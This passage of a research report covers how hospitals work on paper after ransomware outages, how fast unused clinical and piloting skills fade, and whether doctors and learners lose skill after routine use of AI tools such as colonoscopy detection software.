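| Remote translation service | Johnson Memorial | Used Google Translate with a woman in labour |
| Records of patients' blood groups | Hillel Yaffe | Gave as few transfusions as possible |
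| List of clinic appointments | Hillel Yaffe | Saw whoever arrived |
| Remote access to scans | Hillel Yaffe | Photographed the images with smartphones |
| Records showing which instruments were sterile | Dax, France | Cancelled operations |

A plan for losing the patient record would cover few of these. Many of the substitutes also take up staff who already have extra work. Normally, a nurse can leave a labour room because an alert will sound elsewhere if the baby's heart rate drops. Without the alerts, each occupied room needs its own nurse.

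In social media posts that Straw and colleagues collected, hospital staff also reported losing pagers, electronic door locks, networked laboratory fridges and the pneumatic tubes that carry blood samples. The tubes show how hard it is to plan without checking the equipment, because some hospitals use them as a backup when other systems fail. Downtime instructions in Prince Edward Island tell wards to send drug orders to the pharmacy by tube, and some of van Boven's interviewees relied on tubes when email failed.

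Repairs also take longer when a hospital has not listed the systems it depends on. The HSE had 1,087 software applications but no prepared list of the clinical systems to restore first. PwC found that the response teams therefore could not at first focus on the most important work. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the HSE had a documented plan for recovering only its user account system after a large ransomware attack. It also reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

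A ranked list of the systems that matter most to patients would have helped, but a hospital also has to know how its systems depend on each other. IT staff told van Boven and colleagues that they often had to restore several supporting applications before they could restore the one doctors needed.

### Paper and computer records side by side

Partial failures can be confusing in a way that total ones are not. The six-day outage at the Australian hospital began in May 2017, when its IT staff installed a large number of security updates to prevent an attack while WannaCry was spreading around the world. One update wrongly identified hospital staff as intruders and blocked their logins. People who had already logged in could keep working as normal, but colleagues who came later could not get in.

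For a time, some staff at the 700-bed hospital were recording care on the computer and others on paper. Several of Dave and colleagues' interviewees called this a "dangerous zone". A nurse with only the paper chart might repeat a dose that a colleague had recorded electronically, and a doctor with only the electronic record could miss a new order on paper.

The system also appeared to recover, and staff began reconciliation, but then it went down again. Managers eventually closed the electronic record to all inpatient wards and kept it running for the emergency department and outpatient clinics. This gave each ward a single set of records, but one interviewee complained that the order to switch to paper had come late. Staff know they need the fallback when a system fails completely, but here someone had to decide to stop using a system that still partly worked.

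Returning to the computer again created a risk of having two sets of records, so the hospital used a checklist and switched patients back to the electronic record one room at a time. A doctor copied each patient's drug orders into the computer, and a pharmacist checked them. The team also entered the last dose the patient had received, so that the next would not be given too soon, and then told the patient's nurse that the electronic record was in use again. The transfer took two days of intensive work. At a US hospital that Dave and colleagues cite, the transfer took more than a week after an outage of only 33 hours.

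This hospital coped much better with a long outage than Sky Lakes did. The staff who spoke to Dave and colleagues were mostly positive about it and knew of no harm to patients, although the researchers interviewed only nine people and did not check clinical data. The hospital had detailed downtime guidelines and practised with planned outages four times a year, always at night. Perhaps more importantly, it lost much less than Sky Lakes, since its telephones, email, loudspeakers and emergency department record still worked. The outage lasted much longer than a typical downtime plan allows for, but most of what such a plan otherwise relies on was still available.

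### The following weeks

Repairs after an attack take weeks because technicians cannot simply switch the old systems back on. Hillel Yaffe built a new network, reinstalled its software and scanned the old data for malware before anyone could use it. The laboratory system returned in the first week after the attack, imaging in the second, patient records in the fourth and email after eight weeks. Sky Lakes also had to rebuild its network and restored its patient records four weeks after the attack. Investigators can add to the delay. In one of van Boven's cases, a member of staff described "being held hostage, and not only by the ransomware", when authorities took months to clear the hospital's systems.

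The HSE took more than four months to recover, even though the attackers released the decryption key after six days. A month after the attack, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications. It had backed up its data to offline tape only periodically, so PwC considered it highly likely that, without the key, the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data and taken considerably longer to recover. The HSE was fortunate to get the key, so a hospital that uses the Irish case to decide how long its fallback must last may plan for too short an outage.

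During such a period, hospitals keep treating patients, but fewer of them. Hillel Yaffe averaged 143 operations a week in the weeks after the attack, compared with 243 in the same part of 2019. Its average bed occupancy was 64%, compared with 83%. Emergency visits were lowest in the second week after the attack, at just over 1,500, compared with about 2,500 in a normal week. The numbers of births and heart catheterisations did not change significantly.

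Abbou and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to the return of the patient records, laboratory and imaging systems. That is plausible, but weekly figures from one hospital cannot establish it. Staff were also getting used to working on paper, and patients who had heard about the attack on the news may have been gradually coming back.

When the written plan fails, staff usually create another one as they work. Hillel Yaffe had prepared for a complete computer shutdown, yet it still took two or three days to produce a full set of forms. Technicians gave the wards laptops with mobile internet connections so that doctors could look up patients' histories in a national database outside the hospital's network. The printer network was also down, so they had to plug the laptops directly into printers. In most of the hospitals that van Boven and colleagues studied, teams gradually became more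 efficient.

Improvised methods may work well, but nobody has tested them, and a colleague from another ward may not know them. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues, 2021) examines an English teaching hospital that lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance, but staff relied mainly on informal workarounds. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, but staff disagreed strongly about whether a major safety incident could have happened.

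University Medical Center in Lubbock, Texas, lost its electronic records and other essential systems for nearly two months after a ransomware attack in September 2024, almost twice as long as Sky Lakes went without its computers. Its nursing leaders say that paper allowed staff to keep recording information, managing treatment and providing continuous care, according to *Nurse leaders discuss lessons learned from cyberattack*, a summary from AONL, an association of nursing leaders. They credit teamwork and staff resilience, and they urge other hospitals to prepare to work on paper. They led the response themselves, and the summary contains no figures on errors, delays or deaths. It is good evidence that a hospital can stay open on paper for nearly two months, but not that its patients were as safe as usual.

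The longer an outage lasts, the more paper records staff have to deal with afterward. Hospitals in van Boven's study lost some of their charts and found others incomplete or illegible. Staff scanned most of the paper into the electronic record and typed in only the most important details. One hospital paid people to work extra hours entering all the drug and test orders before it restarted the system. Departments also argued about which should get access back first. Disruption may continue after the system restarts. Johnson Memorial used paper records for a month but needed almost six months to resume near-normal operations, and its billing department could not send claims on time for months.

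### The attacks of autumn 2026

Two recent attacks show that the effects on a hospital depend heavily on which systems it loses. On Monday 26 October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system sent a phone alert telling employees to unplug their desktop computers and disconnect mobile devices from the Wi-Fi. It diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). By Wednesday, all its facilities were fully functional (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*).

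Officials said the attack had reached only the devices staff use, not the core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). That may explain the quick recovery. The attackers also claimed to be offering the decryption keys for free because they had not known the devices helped to treat patients. The hospital was back to normal at about the stage of an outage when the procedures at Sky Lakes stopped working, so its experience is little evidence of whether its plans would have survived a longer one.

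The attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe the following month was much more like the earlier cases. Computers and telephones failed on a Saturday evening, and the problem at first looked like a technical fault, Antoniuk reports. By Tuesday, staff still could not open patients' records. They were processing prescriptions and collecting laboratory results by hand, and couriers were carrying messages between departments. The hospital had suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns and cancelled some operations, consultations and scans until at least the end of the week. It also encouraged patients to bring their paper records, prescriptions and test results to appointments, as Hillel Yaffe had done five years earlier.

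## Which skills are missing when staff return to paper, and how fast do unused skills fade?

Staff who return to paper have to work without ready-made orders, programmed pumps and automatic alerts. Some have lost the skills to do this, and some never learned them. Others have the skills but lack the information they need to use them, a problem that more practice would not have solved.

### Four tasks that staff have to do themselves

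A doctor admitting a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, can normally open a standard electronic list of treatments and tests to order. On paper, the doctor has to remember the list and write it out. ASPR TRACIE advises hospitals to print order sheets in advance for doctors who are used to computer templates. It also suggests that whoever creates a new electronic list should write a short paper version at the same time, because screenshots of the ordering pages are not good enough.

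Writing orders and charts by hand is the clearest case of never-skilling, because the junior doctors who struggled with paper in Straw and colleagues' review had never learned to do it. ASPR TRACIE suggests asking retired clerks, nurses and doctors, who are familiar with paper, to help write downtime procedures and to coach staff during an outage.

Calculating a drip rate is simple arithmetic, but a mistake can be dangerous. To run a litre of fluid over eight hours through tubing that gives 20 drops per millilitre, a nurse needs about 42 drops a minute. For many drugs, the nurse also has to allow for the concentration in the bag and the patient's weight. Nurses don't need to do this calculation with a programmed pump. ASPR TRACIE warns that some clinicians may never have learned it (never-skilling), but gives no figures. Experienced nurses may also have lost the skill, particularly in intensive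 care, where computers often do the calculations. ASPR TRACIE mentions phone apps as a substitute, but the nurse still has to enter the right numbers and notice an absurd answer.

Allergies are mostly a problem of missing information rather than skill. Straw and colleagues found a report of radiographers who could not check whether patients were allergic to the dye used in some scans. Surgeons also warned that they could miss that an older patient with a fracture was taking blood thinners. Clinicians cannot look up an allergy recorded only in a locked computer, though a careful one may learn of it by asking the patient or a relative. But recognising that two drugs interact takes knowledge, which a doctor who has always relied on alerts may not have. Their review does not show whether the doctors and nurses had lost this knowledge or never acquired it.

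The cancer doctors who reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory had lost access to a cloud-based system. They evidently still knew enough to attempt it, so their case is weak evidence of either deskilling or never-skilling. They lacked a reliable record, and a memory error could have given a patient a toxic dose. Skill also could not make up for delayed laboratory tests. Doctors giving high doses of methotrexate, a cancer drug that needs close monitoring, had to wait longer for the blood results that guide treatment.

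### Hospitals that reported few problems

A return to paper can go well. On 7 July 2025, a cyberattack stopped electronic prescribing at a psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen, Germany. In *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026) reviewed the prescription records of 250 inpatients from two weekends when staff had to prescribe on paper, and from the month that followed. They sorted errors into ten types and rated their severity from 1 to 4.

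They found two minor errors in copying out a painkiller prescription, one on each weekend, which is fewer than one error per 100 patients. They found none in the following month, and reported that staff adapted quickly and treatment continued without delays or harm.

This is encouraging, but it does not establish that prescribing on paper is as safe as prescribing by computer. Eberlein and colleagues do not report how many prescriptions staff wrote, so nobody can calculate the number of errors per prescription. A review of records can also miss a mistake that left no trace on the chart. The team found no errors in a whole month, in contrast to its earlier, unpublished findings, which could mean that prescribing had improved or that the review was less likely to catch errors. Psychiatric wards also rarely need the drips and chemotherapy that cause most concern elsewhere, and Eberlein and colleagues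 do not report how many of the prescribers had used paper before.

Some of the Romanian hospitals attacked in February 2024 were much more demanding places to work on paper. Ransomware hit Hipocrate, a widely used hospital record system, encrypting data from 26 hospitals, and another 74 connected facilities went offline, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Knocks 100 Romanian Hospitals Offline*. BBC's *Ransomware attack hits dozens of Romanian hospitals* reported that children's and emergency hospitals were among those affected and that some doctors had to use pen and paper. Officials said recent backups had reduced the impact.

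One hospital recorded 180 admissions on paper on the first Monday. "Everything is done on paper, just as we did years ago," said Mirela Grosu, who managed a regional cancer institute, in CyberTalk's *100 hospitals offline due to cyber attack* (2024). Her remark suggests that at least some of the staff already knew how to work on paper, unlike the junior doctors in Straw and colleagues' review. Recent experience of paper may have made the change easier, though Grosu did not say so. We also can't tell much from a manager's description on the first working day about how many mistakes her staff made.

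Almost all the direct evidence on skills in hospital outages is testimony of this kind. Even in intensive care, where a wrong dose can do harm within minutes, one study in Straw and colleagues' review found no systematic data on near misses during an attack in India. Case studies of attacks are also limited because they begin when the system fails. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test the same nurses on dose calculations and paper charts before they start using an electronic system and again years later. To measure never-skilling, they would have to compare nurses who trained on paper with similar nurses who did not. Without such tests, estimates of how fast the skills fade have to come from other kinds of work.

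### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists usually study forgetting by training people to do a task, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice. To compare very different tasks, they divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If the loss is one standard deviation, the average person scores lower after the break than about 84 out of 100 people did before it.

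In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined 189 comparisons from 53 earlier articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their results for 178 of these comparisons. Tatel then repeated the analysis with a new search for studies from the same period, counting only tasks with a physical component. The table gives the average loss of skill in standard deviations, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

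| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks | Tatel, accuracy on physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | None (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
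| More than 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill the longer they go without using it, but their figures do not show a steady decline. People tested within a week had apparently lost more than those tested after one to three months. An individual's forgetting would not follow that pattern. The rows compare different people doing different tasks, and several contain only a few comparisons. Tatel's narrower set is more plausible, with little loss in the first week and a large loss after a year, although the one-year figure comes from only seven comparisons. Neither column is precise enough for a hospital to predict how much skill its nurses will have lost by a particular month.

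Skill loss also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mainly mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations and speed by 0.33. A 2013 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which included only tasks relevant to organisations, found smaller losses overall, but people again did worse on mainly mental tasks.

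A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that each additional month without use reduces accuracy by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. At these rates, people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Someone who has not done a task for a year may therefore still work at a reasonable pace but make many more mistakes.

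People can sometimes protect their accuracy by slowing down, which makes speed and accuracy hard to separate. A slow but correct answer may count as a success in an experiment, but a nurse on a ward where every job already takes longer than usual may not have time to slow down.

These rates apply only to skills that involve physical movement, such as inserting a breathing tube, and not to a drip-rate calculation on its own. Arthur and colleagues' results suggest that such mental skills fade faster, so the newer figures may be too optimistic for much of what staff do on paper. Most of the research also covers short breaks. In the dissertation version of the analysis, nearly half of the breaks lasted less than a week, and only 14 of 493 lasted more than a year. A hospital that has used electronic records for ten years is far outside this range.

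People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes one of the earliest experiments, in which a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, learned to type and tested himself again after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. Early experimenters usually could not match their old performance at first, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to reach it. They were testing themselves or a few colleagues, so the exact times mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that a nurse who once used paper charts could become useful during a long outage much sooner than one who has never seen them, though neither would be much help on the first night without some preparation.

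### What medical studies add

In studies of medical procedures, some skills fade much faster than others. Skills in managing a patient's airway and using a defibrillator decline four to six months after training, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, while the skill of inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. Estimates for keyhole surgery also vary. *Surgery and technical skill decay* found no precise timescale and reported that medical students lost some of the harder keyhole skills in as little as 11 weeks.

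Some skills last better than the general averages suggest. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their improvement in speed and about 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, although the true figure for errors could be anywhere from 25% to 92%. They dropped the needle a median of 10 times, compared with 2 just after training, but they did not make more unnecessary holes in the tube they were stitching. A single score can therefore hide a large decline in one part of a task when another part has hardly changed.

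Most of these studies tested students and other novices. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review, found that 81% of the studies it covered had measured retention to see whether a teaching method worked, and that there was little data on fully qualified doctors. Novices may forget faster than people who used a skill for years before a machine took it over.

Researchers disagree about whether skill at difficult tasks fades faster. Wang and colleagues found that people retained some kinds of complex task better than simple ones, perhaps because they had to learn the complex ones more thoroughly. Surgical studies tend to find that people retain complex tasks less well. According to Gan and Gan, a 2020 review of safety-critical jobs by Vlasblom and colleagues concluded that retention depends on the initial training, on practice or refreshers, and on the complexity of the task.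 All three would differ between a nurse who ran a ward on paper for a decade and a colleague who attended one lecture on downtime procedures.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are in some ways a better comparison than medical students for experienced hospital staff, because they learned to do the work by hand and then spent years supervising a machine. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the steps, picturing where the aircraft was and doing mental calculations.

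*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the same happens to pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. The 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in the study had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, including more than 600 in the previous year. In a simulator, they flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away instead of landing. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use and counted how often they strayed from their assigned course, speed or altitude.

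The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. Yet when they flew the arrival this way, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 with full automation, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse in the busier missed approach, where they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with one of the two manual set-ups and 2 of 32 with the other.

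The pilots had more serious trouble when they had to do the thinking. All 16 had trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none had recently practised without the computer's planned route. Fifteen could still do the simple step of tuning in to a beacon. But while navigating this way, the pilots missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by an average of nearly 4,700 feet, compared with an average altitude error of about 730 feet in the hand-flying test on arrival. Errors that large look more like forgotten steps than poor hand-flying. When the researchers switched off the warnings for faulty instruments, the pilots also had trouble recognising the failures themselves.

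One possible reason is that pilots stop following the flight in their heads when a computer does the navigation. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Their performance on the mental tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. If this explanation is right, a nurse who routinely estimates what a pump's rate should be before looking at the screen may keep more of the skill than one who just accepts the number.

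Casner and colleagues studied only 16 volunteers and had no earlier test results for them, so they could show which tasks the pilots found difficult but not how much ability each pilot had lost. Whether skills count as "mostly intact" also depends on the standard used. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but the Flight Safety Foundation reports that their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Hand skills may last longer than thinking skills and still fall below the required standard, and people's confidence in their own ability is a poor measure of it.

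### Why long experience is not enough

The most useful finding for choosing who should take over is that recent practice was a better predictor of how well airline pilots flew by hand than total flying experience or time since flight school. Gan and Gan report this result from *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), in which 126 randomly selected pilots flew a precision approach by hand, using only the basic instrument readings. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had also found a link between recent flying and manual handling in simulator tests.

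Random selection makes the 2016 result more convincing than one from volunteers, who may be unusually confident or keen. The result does not prove that practice caused the difference, since pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. But it fits the experiments in which people performed worse after a break. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend extra manual training for long-haul crews, who make few flights each month, or schedules that let them fly short routes more often.

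No comparable study has ranked nurses by how recently they worked on paper, so applying this to a hospital is an extrapolation, but it gives managers a reason to be careful about relying on seniority. A nurse with 20 years of experience may have spent the last ten using electronic charts and programmed pumps. That nurse will probably be better than a new colleague at noticing that a patient is getting worse, a skill nurses use every day whether they work on paper or with electronic systems. But for calculating the next dose by hand, a colleague with five years of experience who did it last month may be the safer choice.

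## Does routine work with AI weaken performance without it?

In Casner's study, airline pilots had trouble navigating without the computer that usually did it for them. Doctors who work with AI every day might also get worse at the tasks it does for them, but the evidence is mixed. One study found that experienced doctors working without AI detected fewer bowel growths after their hospitals introduced it, while two others found no decline. Several experiments show that AI can leave learners less able to work alone, depending on how they use it.

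The evidence on doctors comes mainly from colonoscopy. An endoscopist uses a camera to inspect the lining of the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Many doctors do some colonoscopies with AI and some without it, so researchers can measure their unaided performance in ordinary work.

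### The fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 for a trial. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged 28 years of experience, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary by a Stanford specialist.

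The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. (The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the later rate as 22.1%, which makes little difference.)

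The most dangerous findings did not become rarer. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. There were too few such findings to rule out a decline, but the results suggest that the doctors mainly missed less serious growths.

The study made a before-and-after comparison and had no centres without AI for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, for example, although this should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the estimated fall in the odds of finding an adenoma was slightly larger, at 31% compared with about 27% in the raw figures.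 Zhou is mainly concerned about differences that nobody recorded. It is also unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned every later patient to a colonoscopy without AI.

Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the introduction of AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The larger number includes colonoscopies with AI, but it may not reflect the centres' whole workload because the study excluded some patients. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

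The detection rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. A problem at one centre therefore cannot explain the whole result, but a change affecting all four could. Romańczyk told Brumfiel (2025), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, that he believed the drop was real, but he acknowledged that the researchers could not control many variables. He still thinks AI helps him do better colonoscopies.

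The journal published three letters about the study in December 2025. Kyle Lam raised the possible effect on less experienced doctors. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were concerned about serrated polyps, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, which the Polish study had not counted. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that the result was no reason to give up AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that the field needed good clinical trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine".

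The reply also describes a possible problem with trials of AI. In a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. If earlier use of AI had made doctors in the comparison groups worse at working without it, the trials would overstate AI's benefit. Zhou notes that finding out would require checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had been using AI.

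### Two studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial tested doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after they had stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they did 5,013. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

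| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they still found polyps more often than at the start, but almost all of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of these doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors did not benefit from AI and did not get significantly worse after it was removed.

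Six doctors had a lower detection rate after AI than before, five had a higher one, and the researchers classed two as unchanged. The individual results for the three doctors who did very few colonoscopies in the last phase mean very little. The group results are more reliable but do not rule out some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

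Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers paired similar patients from each, which left 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. The study involved 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026), none of them novices.

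Okumura and colleagues grouped the doctors by their adenoma detection rate from before the hospital introduced AI. They then kept a running score of the colonoscopies done without AI to see whether results drifted above or below an acceptable level. Doctors who started with a rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change. Across the study, the doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 32.4% without it, according to a conference report on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025).

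This is good evidence against a large and lasting decline at that hospital. It is weaker evidence that AI taught the better doctors anything, because all the doctors used AI some of the time and might have improved over three years anyway. The doctors also averaged only about 44 colonoscopies each without AI, too few to follow individuals closely. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. It also describes the decline in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included only experienced ones.

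### Why the results might differ

The disagreement is not between rival camps. Mori is a co-author of the Polish and Norwegian papers and of the Japanese conference report.

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results differ mainly because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If working with AI makes doctors less attentive for a while, the effect could wear off once they stop. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI in other rooms, and they did not get worse. Timing could explain all three results only if the decline fades even while doctors keep using AI. The Polish study covered just the first three months, so its doctors may have been adjusting to a new way of working, but nobody has tested this.

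Another possible reason is that the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian team left out polyps under 5 millimetres. AI helps most with detecting small growths, so doctors may come to rely on it most for those. If so, the Norwegian trial would have missed much of the loss. That would also fit the Polish finding that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

Doctors also differ in how much they rely on AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it.

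Finally, chance could account for much of the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results, because a true fall of two to five points would be within the margin of error of both studies. The evidence so far fits a small or temporary effect on experienced doctors better than a large permanent one, but none of the studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

The Norwegian design is the most relevant to an organisation planning to take work back from AI, because it measures how people work after the AI is removed. However, it averages their performance over several months without AI. Doctors could have done badly in the first week and then recovered, and the average would barely change.

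### Lost skill, less effort and too much trust

A doctor may miss an adenoma because they can no longer recognise it, or because working with AI has left them in the habit of looking less carefully. When AI is on, they may also miss one because the software did not mark it. These causes can't be told apart from the detection rate alone, but each needs a different remedy.

A doctor who had lost skill would miss more adenomas even when searching as carefully and for as long as before, and would need practice to recover. To test for lost skill, researchers could show doctors recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas before they start using AI and again months later, and compare them with doctors who never used it. None of the three colonoscopy studies included such a test.

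Reduced effort could disappear much faster, perhaps as soon as a doctor realises that the AI is off. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, which both Zhou and the Polish team cite, provides some evidence of how the habit might form. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically. The experiment did not show whether they also search less when AI is off. Researchers could find out by tracking eye movements and inspection time on days without AI. If reduced effort is the problem, telling staff at the start of an outage to slow down and search the whole bowel might restore much of their performance.

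Van de Sande and colleagues describe a related change that they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This may benefit patients while the AI works, but it becomes dangerous if the hospital does not preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The letter therefore recommends that hospitals separately measure performance with and without AI.

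Automation bias, or too much trust in AI, cannot directly explain the Polish result, because the software was off during the colonoscopies that the researchers compared. Other studies do provide evidence of this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another study, mistaken AI advice misled even doctors who had been trained to understand AI. But doctors do not always defer to AI. In a randomised trial of difficult diagnoses, doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

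Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team responded in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also weakens the study, because if the groups differed in how many patients had cancer, they may also have differed in how many had adenomas.

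Turning the machine off ends this kind of deference immediately, but lost skill and reduced effort matter once staff have to do the work themselves.

### What learners miss

Experienced doctors had the skill before they began using AI, but learners who use AI may never acquire it, a risk called never-skilling. Researchers can study this risk with ordinary randomised experiments, in which they give some learners access to AI, then take it away and test everyone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the main experiments.

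Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school students learning mathematics. One group practised with a tutor based on GPT-4 that would give them answers. They did 48% better on the practice problems than a control group that practised without AI, but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Another group's tutor used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably different from the control group's. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the large gains in practice did not lead to better exam results.

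Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar problem among people already skilled in their field. They asked professional software engineers to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code. Engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the average engineer with AI scored lower than roughly 77 in 100 of those without it.

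Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn about as well as usual, while those who handed the work to the AI tended to learn less. Two other studies in Fan's review found a similar pattern:

- In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people, access to AI raised scores on a later unaided test by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain was still there a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away.
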